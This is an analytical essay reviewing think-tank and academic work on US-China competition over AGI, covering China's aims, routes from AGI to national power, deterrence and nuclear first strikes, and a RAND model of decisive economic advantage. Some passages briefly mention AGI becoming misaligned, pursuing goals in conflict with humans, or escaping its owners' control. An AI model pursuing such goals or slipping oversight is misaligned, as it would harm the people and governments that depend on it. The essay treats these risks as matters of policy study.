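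Players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to check a company's technical claims. An independent organization tested Astra and published the results immediately, but people still disagreed. An adviser who heard only the 99.9 percent result might have told the president that AGI had arrived, while one who heard only the 62.7 percent result might have said it was still some way off. Officials could avoid this confusion by agreeing in advance on the test and the tools the model may use, but they would still have to decide whether a system that solves every puzzle is AGI.

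## CNAS on China's aims and on how AGI could become national power

Several of RAND's exercises begin with China racing toward AGI or pulling ahead in some part of AI. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes asks whether China is racing and what China or the United States would gain by winning. He calls his method "informed speculation", grounded in the history of competition between the two countries. He leaves aside when AGI will arrive and focuses on how a government would turn it into wealth, military strength or influence.

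### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and describes the approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He therefore concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

A mix is a fair description of China's aims because its central leadership, city governments, state institutes and private companies want different things. China specialists seem to disagree partly because they rely on evidence about different groups.

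The case that China is not racing to AGI is strongest for its central government. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. The Wire China argued in September 2025 that China did not appear to be racing to AGI, even as American commissions and think tanks called for a Manhattan Project to reach it first.

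Most Chinese developers also talk less about AGI than American ones do, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. They compete on efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because Beijing wants them to. It is hard to tell how much each reason matters, because a company that can't get enough chips to race for AGI looks much like one that doesn't want to. Donald Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, described in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), may partly test this. If Chinese companies use the extra chips mainly to train frontier models, the shortage was probably holding them back.

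In *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A company that expected the first AGI to bring a decisive advantage would have little reason to publish its best work, though one that was behind might publish to win customers.

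This openness may not last. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. But lab leaders at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai said the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Limits would suggest that Beijing had begun to treat these models as strategic assets, although it might also impose them to prevent cyberattacks.

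The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the opposing case that China's emphasis on practical uses of AI does not show indifference to AGI, because widespread use and frontier research support each other. Local governments began AGI pilot programs in 2020, and by April 2025 Shanghai had an official classification of AGI subfields. That month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

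That last point seems right, but the quotations are weaker evidence. Xi was talking about AI in general, and the leader of almost any large country might say the same. City programs may show only that local officials know the AGI label attracts money.

The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes a policy instruction for researchers to "explore pathways" toward AGI, or 通用人工智能. The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models, using the same word, 通用, for "general-purpose". Some officials may therefore picture a versatile tool more than a machine that matches human abilities.

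Some Chinese researchers are pursuing AGI by routes other than large language models, which many American companies regard as the most promising path. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) find in *China's Embodied AI* that China treats embodied AI, meaning AI built into robots, drones and vehicles, as a critical path to AGI. Earlier that year, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) reported in *Wuhan's AI Development* that leading state-funded institutes were exploring alternatives to large models. If one of these approaches worked, American analysts who compared only language models could miss how close China was to AGI.

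But a country with a huge manufacturing sector has good reasons to build smart robots even if it has no interest in AGI. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, report that Beijing thinks true AI dominance will come from machines that can act on their own in the physical world. China could reach that goal with many specialized robots and no general intelligence.

Chinese companies provide the clearest evidence of interest in AGI. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to a general reluctance to discuss it. By November 2026 others were speaking openly about AI that improves itself. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese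 companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Such statements help companies attract investors and staff, so they are better evidence of what the companies want to be known for than of how they spend their money.

Party publications have also begun to discuss the dangers. In November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The article shows that people close to the leadership are thinking about very powerful AI, which could lead them to restrain it or to try to build it first.

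Stokes's conclusion still looks about right, though most developments since August support the part about AGI rising on the agenda. In December 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said China did not strike him as "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. It is now harder to say that about Chinese companies. A national program with a budget and a deadline, like the one in RAND's Two Moonshots script, would be much stronger evidence of a state race than any of these statements.

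### How AGI could become power

A country that won a race to AGI would still have to find ways to use it. Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the balance of power, and looks for limits on each to "inject some realism" into the debate. His condition that AGI must do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives helps show where each mechanism could fail.

**Economic growth.** AGI could let a country produce more with the same people and equipment, but only if its companies adopt it. In a hypothetical example, AI can do tasks that make up 20 percent of an economy's costs. The United States has AGI that makes those tasks 90 percent cheaper, but only companies that produce 30 percent of output use it, so total costs fall by 5.4 percent (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3). China has weaker AI that makes the same tasks 50 percent cheaper, but companies that produce 80 percent of output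 use it, so its costs fall by 8 percent. China gains more without AGI, and the United States catches up only when its adoption reaches about 44 percent.

The result changes if AGI can do many tasks that weaker AI cannot. If AGI could do tasks that account for 60 percent of costs while China's system could still do only the original 20 percent, the American saving would be 16.2 percent even at 30 percent adoption. Stokes's argument is therefore more convincing for AGI that resembles a good employee than for AGI that can do nearly everything.

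These are also one-time savings. If AGI sped up research enough to add one percentage point to American growth each year, the United States would make up China's lead in the first example in about three years. But greater wealth does not automatically make a country stronger. Cheaper office work does not produce more shipyards, so the government has to tax the gains or direct them toward something it needs.

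**The information environment.** A country could gain influence if people around the world relied on its AI for news, education and advice. The developer could shape what the system told them, and over time this might change which governments they trusted. China is building institutions that could help its AI spread. In July, a Shanghai-based organization launched at the World AI Conference to provide AI infrastructure and training, mainly to developing countries. None of its 29 founding signatories is a major Western democracy.

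This influence depends on people continuing to use and believe the system. Publishing a model's weights helps it spread but also lets others retrain it, so Beijing does not control the output of Qwen's 100,000 variants. AGI might also add little, since ordinary AI can already produce propaganda cheaply. To justify the extra cost, AGI would have to be much more persuasive or much better at choosing whom to persuade.

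**Military capability.** Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI would probably give its owner military advantages but that their exact nature is uncertain. Some ideas take many more steps than others to put to use in war. If AGI designed a better drone, a country would still have to test it, mass-produce it and train people to fight with it. A rival that stole the design might get more out of it if it had more factories.

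Cyber weapons involve fewer steps because software costs almost nothing to copy. Stokes warns that a Chinese company could make a "surprise technological breakthrough" that leads to new cyber weapons, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. But such a weapon can stop working once the target fixes the flaw it exploits, so its owner faces the same pressure to act early that players felt in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise.

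**Loss of control.** By including large-scale misalignment and loss of control among his mechanisms, Stokes allows that AGI could weaken its owner. In the economic example, China gains more because 80 percent of its economy uses AI, but that also leaves it more exposed if the system starts to behave badly. The effect on the balance of power depends on where the damage falls. An accident that spread through the internet might hurt both countries about equally, leaving them much worse off without changing which was stronger.

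**Political effects.** If AGI eliminated jobs or concentrated wealth, it could cause unrest that made a government less able to act abroad. It could also damage alliances if one country kept most of the benefits. Both superpowers face this problem. One article reported that China wants AI to flourish but not at the expense of jobs. In it, CNAS researcher Ruby Scanlon described how hard Beijing had pushed companies to adopt AI. An authoritarian government may be better able to suppress protests, but fear of them may lead it to slow adoption and give up some of the economic gains.

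A weakness of Stokes's approach is that it treats AGI as a tool that people must learn to apply. A sufficiently capable AGI could help with that work, for example by redesigning a company or planning a factory, so adoption might be much faster than it was for electricity or computers. Laws, supply chains and people who resist change would still slow it down, but nobody knows by how much.

### The choices in each of four phases

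The mechanisms could matter before anyone has AGI, because governments act on what they expect. Stokes therefore divides the future into four phases, defined by which countries are pursuing AGI or have it.

In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. Each government has to decide how much to spend on a distant breakthrough and how much on putting existing AI to use. The United States also has to decide which chips to sell to China, and both have to decide whether to discuss the risks while neither is desperate. Stokes thinks the prospects for AI diplomacy have improved since May 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

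In the second phase, one country is on the cusp of AGI. Its rival could try to catch up, negotiate or interfere. Stokes considers sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and suggests that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, reports his reasoning that countries already accept cyberattacks to some extent as a practice short of war. Stokes treats missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, and says bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

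Governments have put up with a lot of cyber spying and some sabotage, but that precedent may not apply here, because they have not had to respond to an attack on a project they believed would determine the balance of power. If the leading country thought its rival would attack again, it might retaliate heavily to prevent that.

American coverage of the report focused on what Washington might do if China were about to win. At present the United States is more likely to be in that position, because evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones. Beijing would then be the one considering sabotage of American data centers. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing them for its own protection. A US strategy that depends on attacking the leader has to allow for a rival that reasons the same way.

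In the third phase, one country has AGI and the other doesn't. The owner has to choose whether to use its advantage quickly or test the system carefully, and whether to share the system with allies. The other country can still try to steal or copy it. Bombing becomes less useful once the owner has stored copies in several places, because destroying the computers an AGI runs on might slow it down without destroying it.

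The last phase, in which both countries have AGI, resembles RAND's Cold War 2. Each side still wants an advantage, but both have reasons to prevent accidents and to keep the most dangerous abilities away from criminals. Stokes and his CNAS colleague Daniel Remler have argued that the two governments could already agree on measures to prevent accidents with military AI without accepting unrealistic limits on innovation. Such measures would be easier to agree on before either side had a large advantage to protect.

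Stokes thinks rivalry and the need to coordinate will remain in tension. He advises policymakers to manage that tension instead of choosing uncontrolled competition or unrealistic cooperation. This advice is sensible but gives little guidance when one measure, such as a cyberattack on a laboratory, would help the United States compete but would also end the talks.

### If nobody can tell when AGI arrives

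These phases are useful to a government only if it knows which one it is in. Stokes acknowledges that they might blur together if AGI's arrival is "neither discrete nor observable". AGI might arrive gradually, with no single moment when a system becomes AGI, or it might arrive in secret.

If AGI arrives gradually, there is no obvious point at which a country is on the cusp of it. One official might say that China reached that point when its models began writing most of their own code, while another might wait until the models could run a research program. Participants at a University of Pennsylvania conference similarly called the "AGI race" ill-defined, according to Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025). But gradual change could also make a crisis less likely, because neither side would feel it had to beat a single deadline.

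Secrecy is probably more dangerous. ChinaTalk outlines three ways China might handle its first model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose cyber abilities alarmed the White House. The developer could publish the model, give trusted ministries and companies access first, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries, so that foreigners heard only rumors. American analysts could test a published model themselves, but they would have to infer a secret model's abilities from electricity use, chip purchases and intercepted messages.

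Such evidence could easily mislead them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that China is close to AGI, and an intelligence system gives a warning 80 percent of the time when China is close and 20 percent of the time when China is not. The probability of a true warning is then 8 percent (0.1 × 0.8), and the probability of a false one is 18 percent (0.9 × 0.2). After a warning, the probability that China is close is 8 divided by 26, or about 31 percent. A president who attacked after every warning would be acting on a false one more than two-thirds of the time.

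The president could wait for a second independent warning, which would raise the probability to about 64 percent. That would still be a poor basis for bombing a nuclear power, and analysts might struggle to find independent evidence. A government that believes in a decisive advantage may also think it doesn't have time to wait.

Researchers disagree about whether this uncertain period is more dangerous than the race itself, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, includes both views. The two dangers make each other worse because a fast race leaves less time to check ambiguous evidence, and that ambiguity makes it harder to trust a rival that offers to slow down.

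### Whether talk of a race helps create one

If a government acts on mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress, the people who influenced those beliefs have some responsibility for the results. Critics argue that American companies and think tanks have helped create the race they describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes this case, drawing on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

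On this account, American fears began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American technology could help Chinese competitors, and defense companies cited Chinese competition to argue for more military spending on AI. After ChatGPT's release, senior Biden officials became more worried about AGI. Many policymakers came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

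Transformer names RAND, SCSP and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the organizations that seem to have shaped the administration's thinking. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei credited a RAND draft for the "entente strategy," under which a group of democracies would build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America asks "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" The question is fair, but funding does not divide the two sides neatly, because Coefficient Giving supports both RAND and CNAS and is also Transformer's main funder.

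Talk of a race can create one only if American beliefs change American policy and Chinese leaders notice and respond by pursuing AGI harder than they otherwise would. There is good evidence for the first step. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that belief in a decisive advantage drives hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, aggressive export controls and a willingness to treat AI as a wartime mobilization.

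There is also some evidence that people in China notice this work. In March 2026, a center at Fudan University in Shanghai published a discussion of the paper on AGI strategy by Predd and colleagues. News coverage can make such work look more hostile than it is. TechRadar ran a headline about bombing Chinese data centers and reported that Stokes's report treats AGI as inevitable, though Stokes only assumes it for the sake of analysis. A Chinese official who saw only that headline would not learn that Stokes doubts China is racing.

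The last step is the hardest to show. China's 2017 plan and the first local AGI programs predate RAND's initiative, which began in December 2023, so the think tanks cannot have caused them. Export controls may have strengthened China's desire for self-reliance, but DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades. Chinese companies could also have become interested in AGI because they saw what American models could do.

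The story of an AI race with China may have a clearer effect within the United States. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many of the people who make this argument to him first say they are not China experts.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans mistake China's ambitions for achievements and keep finding new reasons to feel threatened, even though Chinese models have stayed behind. If no lead is ever large enough, the need to get further ahead can always be used to argue against slowing down.

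The planners reply that the rivalry exists whether or not American think tanks call it a race. CNAS (2026) argued in June that the Chinese party-state treats AI as a tool of statecraft, and that its systems could strengthen China's military operations, surveillance and industry. If the threat is real, saying nothing about it would leave officials less prepared and would not reduce China's capabilities.

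This is a good reason to study Chinese AI, but it does not show that China is racing to AGI. Two countries can compete over chips, trade and Taiwan without either believing that the first to build AGI will dominate the other. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 Capitol roundtable similarly cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

Some planners agree with much of the criticism. Frelinger and Mueller say that an all-out race, driven by expectations of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would endanger the United States. Remler wants policymakers to measure the absolute risks of Chinese models instead of asking who is ahead, because those models could be dangerous even if American ones were better. That approach would still support restricting some Chinese systems but would not require the United States to build AGI first.

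The U.S. and Chinese governments have also cooperated despite talk of a race. On November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting added little detail, so it is too early to know whether either government will change what it builds.

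## Whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead

If the first country to build AGI could dominate all others, neither Washington nor Beijing would have much reason to accept guardrails that slowed its own progress. The best-known argument that it could is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that the leader in superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of one to three years could be enough.

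Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but he puts the coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead. It had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

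Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a few years in AI to become a lead of decades in military technology, because billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 or 30 years, matching the coalition's advantage over Iraq, but a lead of six months would amount to only about five years. He still thinks "mere months" could be decisive, because the leader might have superhuman AI while its rival had only human-level AI, and might be able to shut down the rival's armed forces by hacking them.

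Aschenbrenner's claim depends on how large the lead is, how long it lasts, and whether the leader can use it before rivals respond. The Gulf War is evidence only about the size of a lead, because the coalition had already spent years buying its weapons and training with them, while Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no time to copy the coalition's. A country with superintelligence would at first have only designs for new weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build them quickly, so his argument depends on progress in robotics as well as in AI.

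Aschenbrenner's own account of China suggests that the lead might not last. He wrote that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, that its chips were probably good enough, and that in a decade it had built roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought better algorithms might soon give American laboratories an advantage equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he expected China to steal the algorithms unless security improved. He uses this to argue for much tighter security at the laboratories, but it also means that theft could quickly shrink an advantage he calls decisive.

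### Whether AGI could defeat a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, huge numbers of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes this in the 2025 collection by RAND and Perry World House. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To undo that security, AGI would have to enable a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense.

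A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Suppose an enemy has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 300 is about 5 percent. Even at 99.9 percent each, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one weapon survives.

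The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. A missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city or hidden on the seabed. Fearon points out that Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

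Someone could reply that AGI would detect the smuggling too. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it. He therefore looks for things AGI cannot do, such as predict a coin toss that a general makes in private, or by itself make a large organization agree on thousands of small decisions.

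Fearon's argument is convincing for a lead that develops over several years, because rivals would see it coming and could adapt their forces. It is less certain for the sudden jump Aschenbrenner describes. Building new torpedoes or hiding weapons abroad takes time, so a country that fell behind within months would have to rely on the forces it already had. But the leader would also have only those months to build its drones and sensors, get them into position, and trust them enough to stake the survival of its own cities on them.

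A lead in AGI can still matter between countries with nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends partly on which side cares more. A country can deter an invasion of its homeland by threatening nuclear war, but such threats are less believable when the stakes are lower. AGI could therefore help a country seize or defend territory that neither side would risk its cities for. For instance, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AGI would favor defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where improved sensors can find them.

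### How rivals might respond to a lead

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, while governments cannot tell how close their rivals are. She draws on political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer if everyone could see who was ahead. Once AGI existed, it might also help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

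Her conclusion assumes that governments and competing companies can see information such as test results and the computing power used in training. A government that agreed with Aschenbrenner would try to hide this information, since a short lead is most useful if nobody prepares for it. Kreps acknowledges that an open country could lose out to a secretive one, but says that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so the period of uncertainty would be very long unless development sped up.

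Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem. When he wrote, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the company might relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside experts, who once had months to test some models, often got days or weeks. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. His forecast that AI would probably be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025 was too early. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still waiting for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers.

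Brundage's argument is relevant to how long a lead would last because companies that cut corners also neglect security. He cites RAND research finding that AI companies were years away from reliably stopping skilled government hackers. He expects that other countries will by default stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI. If so, stealing a model would close the gap in the quality of each country's best model much faster than the gap in how many copies each could run.

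Even a false belief that a rival is about to win could provoke an attack. Karl Mueller's contribution to the Perry World House collection describes several ways to prevent one. The leader can protect or hide its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rewards such as shared technology. Threats work poorly against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Sharing technology could make the leader safer, but it would also shrink the lead.

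Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that an ordinary arms control treaty could limit how countries use a lead. Military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would have to examine economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose a "cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military AI recognizable, perhaps through digital watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to gain government customers and avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

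Such a cartel could make it harder for a leading country to use its advantage secretly, and might help its members stay ahead of everyone else. But it would reduce the danger between the United States and China only if both joined. A government that expected a decisive advantage would have little reason to label its best weapons, so the proposal works best if most leaders already doubt that building AGI first would bring such an advantage.

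### Why adoption may matter more than invention

Mitre's point that adopting a military technology matters more than inventing it comes from Michael Horowitz, one of the collection's editors. Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies. He finds that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies through many industries, which required many trained engineers. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States grew more powerful by spreading machine tools and standardized production across its factories.

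Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre took a similar position in a July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay. They describe five AI races between the United States and China, and the subtitle says that America needs more than innovation to compete. A country could therefore invent AGI first and still lose a more important race.

Horowitz's and Ding's work makes a long-term advantage from invention alone less likely. It is weaker evidence against a short one, because a country could use a cyber wonder weapon in the first weeks or months after a breakthrough, without waiting for wide adoption.

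### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

A lead could also grow through ordinary economic competition. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma tries to establish when this would happen. Sytsma says a country has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening its lead, until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance soon enough to matter. The term describes a capacity for dominance, and Sytsma does not assume the leader would use it to coerce anyone.

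He models two countries or alliances, a leader and a follower. With $x$ as the gap in the quality of their technology, $z$ as the gap in how widely they use AI, $h$ as the gap in AI hardware and $y$ as the gap in income, the model is:

$\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z,h)$

$\dot{z} = \xi + \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau \max(z-h,0)$

$\dot{h} = \psi + \mu y + \lambda_h h$

A dot over a letter shows how fast that gap changes per year. The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means equality and a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ represent the leader's temporary head start, which fades after a few months or years.

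The three $\lambda$ terms measure how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader's technology. The other terms measure how the gaps affect one another. Using AI more widely improves the technology ($\beta$), better technology leads to wider use ($\rho$), and higher income pays for more hardware ($\mu$). A shortage of hardware slows the spread of AI ($\tau$). If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the income gap is $x + z$.

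The lead can become self-sustaining in three ways:

- **Self-improving AI:** If $\lambda_x > 0$, a better AI system speeds up research so much that a technology gap tends to widen by itself.
- **Learning from use:** If $\lambda_x$ is negative, the lead can still grow when $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, which leads to wider use, and this happens faster than the follower can catch up.
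- **Reinvestment in hardware:** If hardware is scarce, the condition becomes $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$. The leader spends its extra income on data centers and chips, uses more AI as a result, and learns from that use.

Under the hardware condition, a shortage of chips doesn't necessarily help the follower. Suppose the technology gap shrinks at a rate of 0.1 a year and the hardware gap at 0.2. If the leader reinvests little of its extra income ($\mu = 0.02$), $\beta$ has to exceed 0.9 for the lead to grow. If it reinvests five times as much ($\mu = 0.1$), $\beta$ only has to exceed 0.1. The shortage then protects the leader, because the follower cannot afford to build as fast.

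### An example of a growing and a shrinking gap

An invented example shows that a small difference in feedback can matter a lot. Hardware is plentiful, and the head start has just ended with the technology gap and the usage gap both at 0.2, so the leader's income is about 1.5 times the follower's. Diffusion closes each gap at a rate of 0.2 a year, while feedback from the other gap ($\beta$ and $\rho$, equal here) widens it. The table gives the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's.

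| Strength of feedback | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1, weaker than diffusion | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.2, equal to diffusion | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3, stronger than diffusion | 1.5 | 3.0 | 19 |

The leader starts with the same advantage in every row. In a model like this, the size of the head start affects how far apart the countries end up, but whether the gap grows depends only on the balance between feedback and diffusion.

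This result follows partly from how Sytsma built the model. He keeps the strength of each effect constant, so a follower that is far behind doesn't try any harder to catch up than one that is slightly behind. A real government that saw its rival's income double might spend much more on AI or steal more technology. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers could catch up more easily or tried harder as the gap grew, the gap could stop growing, though perhaps only once it was very large.

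### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The results fell into two groups, one in which the countries converged and one in which they moved further apart.

The leader and the follower converged in about 21 percent of the runs. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the other 28 percent, the gap was set to keep widening but had not become that large.

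A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common. When investment responded quickly, 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start reached that gap, compared with 62 percent of those with a two-year head start. The share of runs that converged barely changed. A slower investment response usually delayed the gap rather than preventing it.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs included self-improving AI by assumption. The ranges also favor learning from use, because $\beta\rho$ averages 0.25, while $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is at most about 0.11 when the technology gap tends to shrink.

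Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included self-improving AI. Roughly 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have lacked it, so only about 5 percent of the runs without it reached that gap, compared with nearly 80 percent of the runs with it. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the 82 exceptions, and learning from use for the other two. Sytsma is right that a country could gain a decisive advantage without self-improving AI, but in his simulations a hundredfold advantage was rare without it.

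The main question is whether $\lambda_x$ could be as high as 0.5. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year and that automating research might quadruple that rate, an increase of 3 × 1.4. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speedup remains as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. That gives about 0.53 (0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4), which he rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the speedup remained, the result would be 0.21.

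He also assumes more than the calculation supports once the leader's technology is more than about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A constant speedup would make the leader pull ahead at a steady rate, but a positive $\lambda_x$ makes it pull ahead faster as the gap grows.

Some of the outcomes labeled "decisive" were also very modest. In the runs where the gap was widening but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. The follower might be on a losing path, but it would have had two decades to change course. RAND's report initially describes falling behind as "essentially permanent," but its conclusion says that a decisive advantage need not be permanent, which fits these results better.

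Sytsma leaves out some effects that could reverse the outcome. He assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. When he relaxes the assumption about labor, a decisive advantage remains possible, though its timing may change. He does not test the assumption about control, but losing control of its AI could wipe out the leader's gains.

If Fearon is right, even a leader with a hundred times a follower's income could not safely invade if the follower kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy several cities. But the leader could offer other countries far more trade, aid and technology, and the follower might slowly lose its allies. Economic dominance might therefore matter most where neither side would consider using nuclear weapons.

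### Why the follower gains most by acting early

In the example above, suppose the follower can reduce feedback from 0.3 to 0.1, perhaps by keeping the leader's AI out of foreign markets. After 20 years, the leader is only 6 percent richer if the follower acts at once, but 49 percent richer if the follower waits ten years. The measure is equally strong in both cases, but waiting leaves the follower with a larger gap to close and less time to close it.

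Sytsma tests two kinds of response in the runs that would otherwise reach a hundredfold gap. Each response starts when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" limits the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to stop the leader's AI from spreading to other countries.

Without self-improving AI, strong denial prevented that gap in 93 percent of cases, and strong containment did so in 19 percent. With self-improving AI, strong denial worked in only 12 percent of cases and strong containment in less than 1 percent. If the follower used strong denial earlier, before the gap reached fivefold, the success rate against self-improving AI rose to about 25 percent.

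Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. His results support this fairly well when AI improves itself, but less well when it doesn't. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early start times, so a follower could wait a while if it was prepared to act forcefully.

In the simulations, the follower imposes denial on the leader. American export controls on China resemble denial, but if the United States is ahead, the leader is imposing them on the follower, so these results do not support them. The follower would be China, which has much less control over the supply of advanced chips. China could restrict exports of minerals that chipmakers need, but Sytsma does not estimate whether any real country could achieve the effects he simulates.

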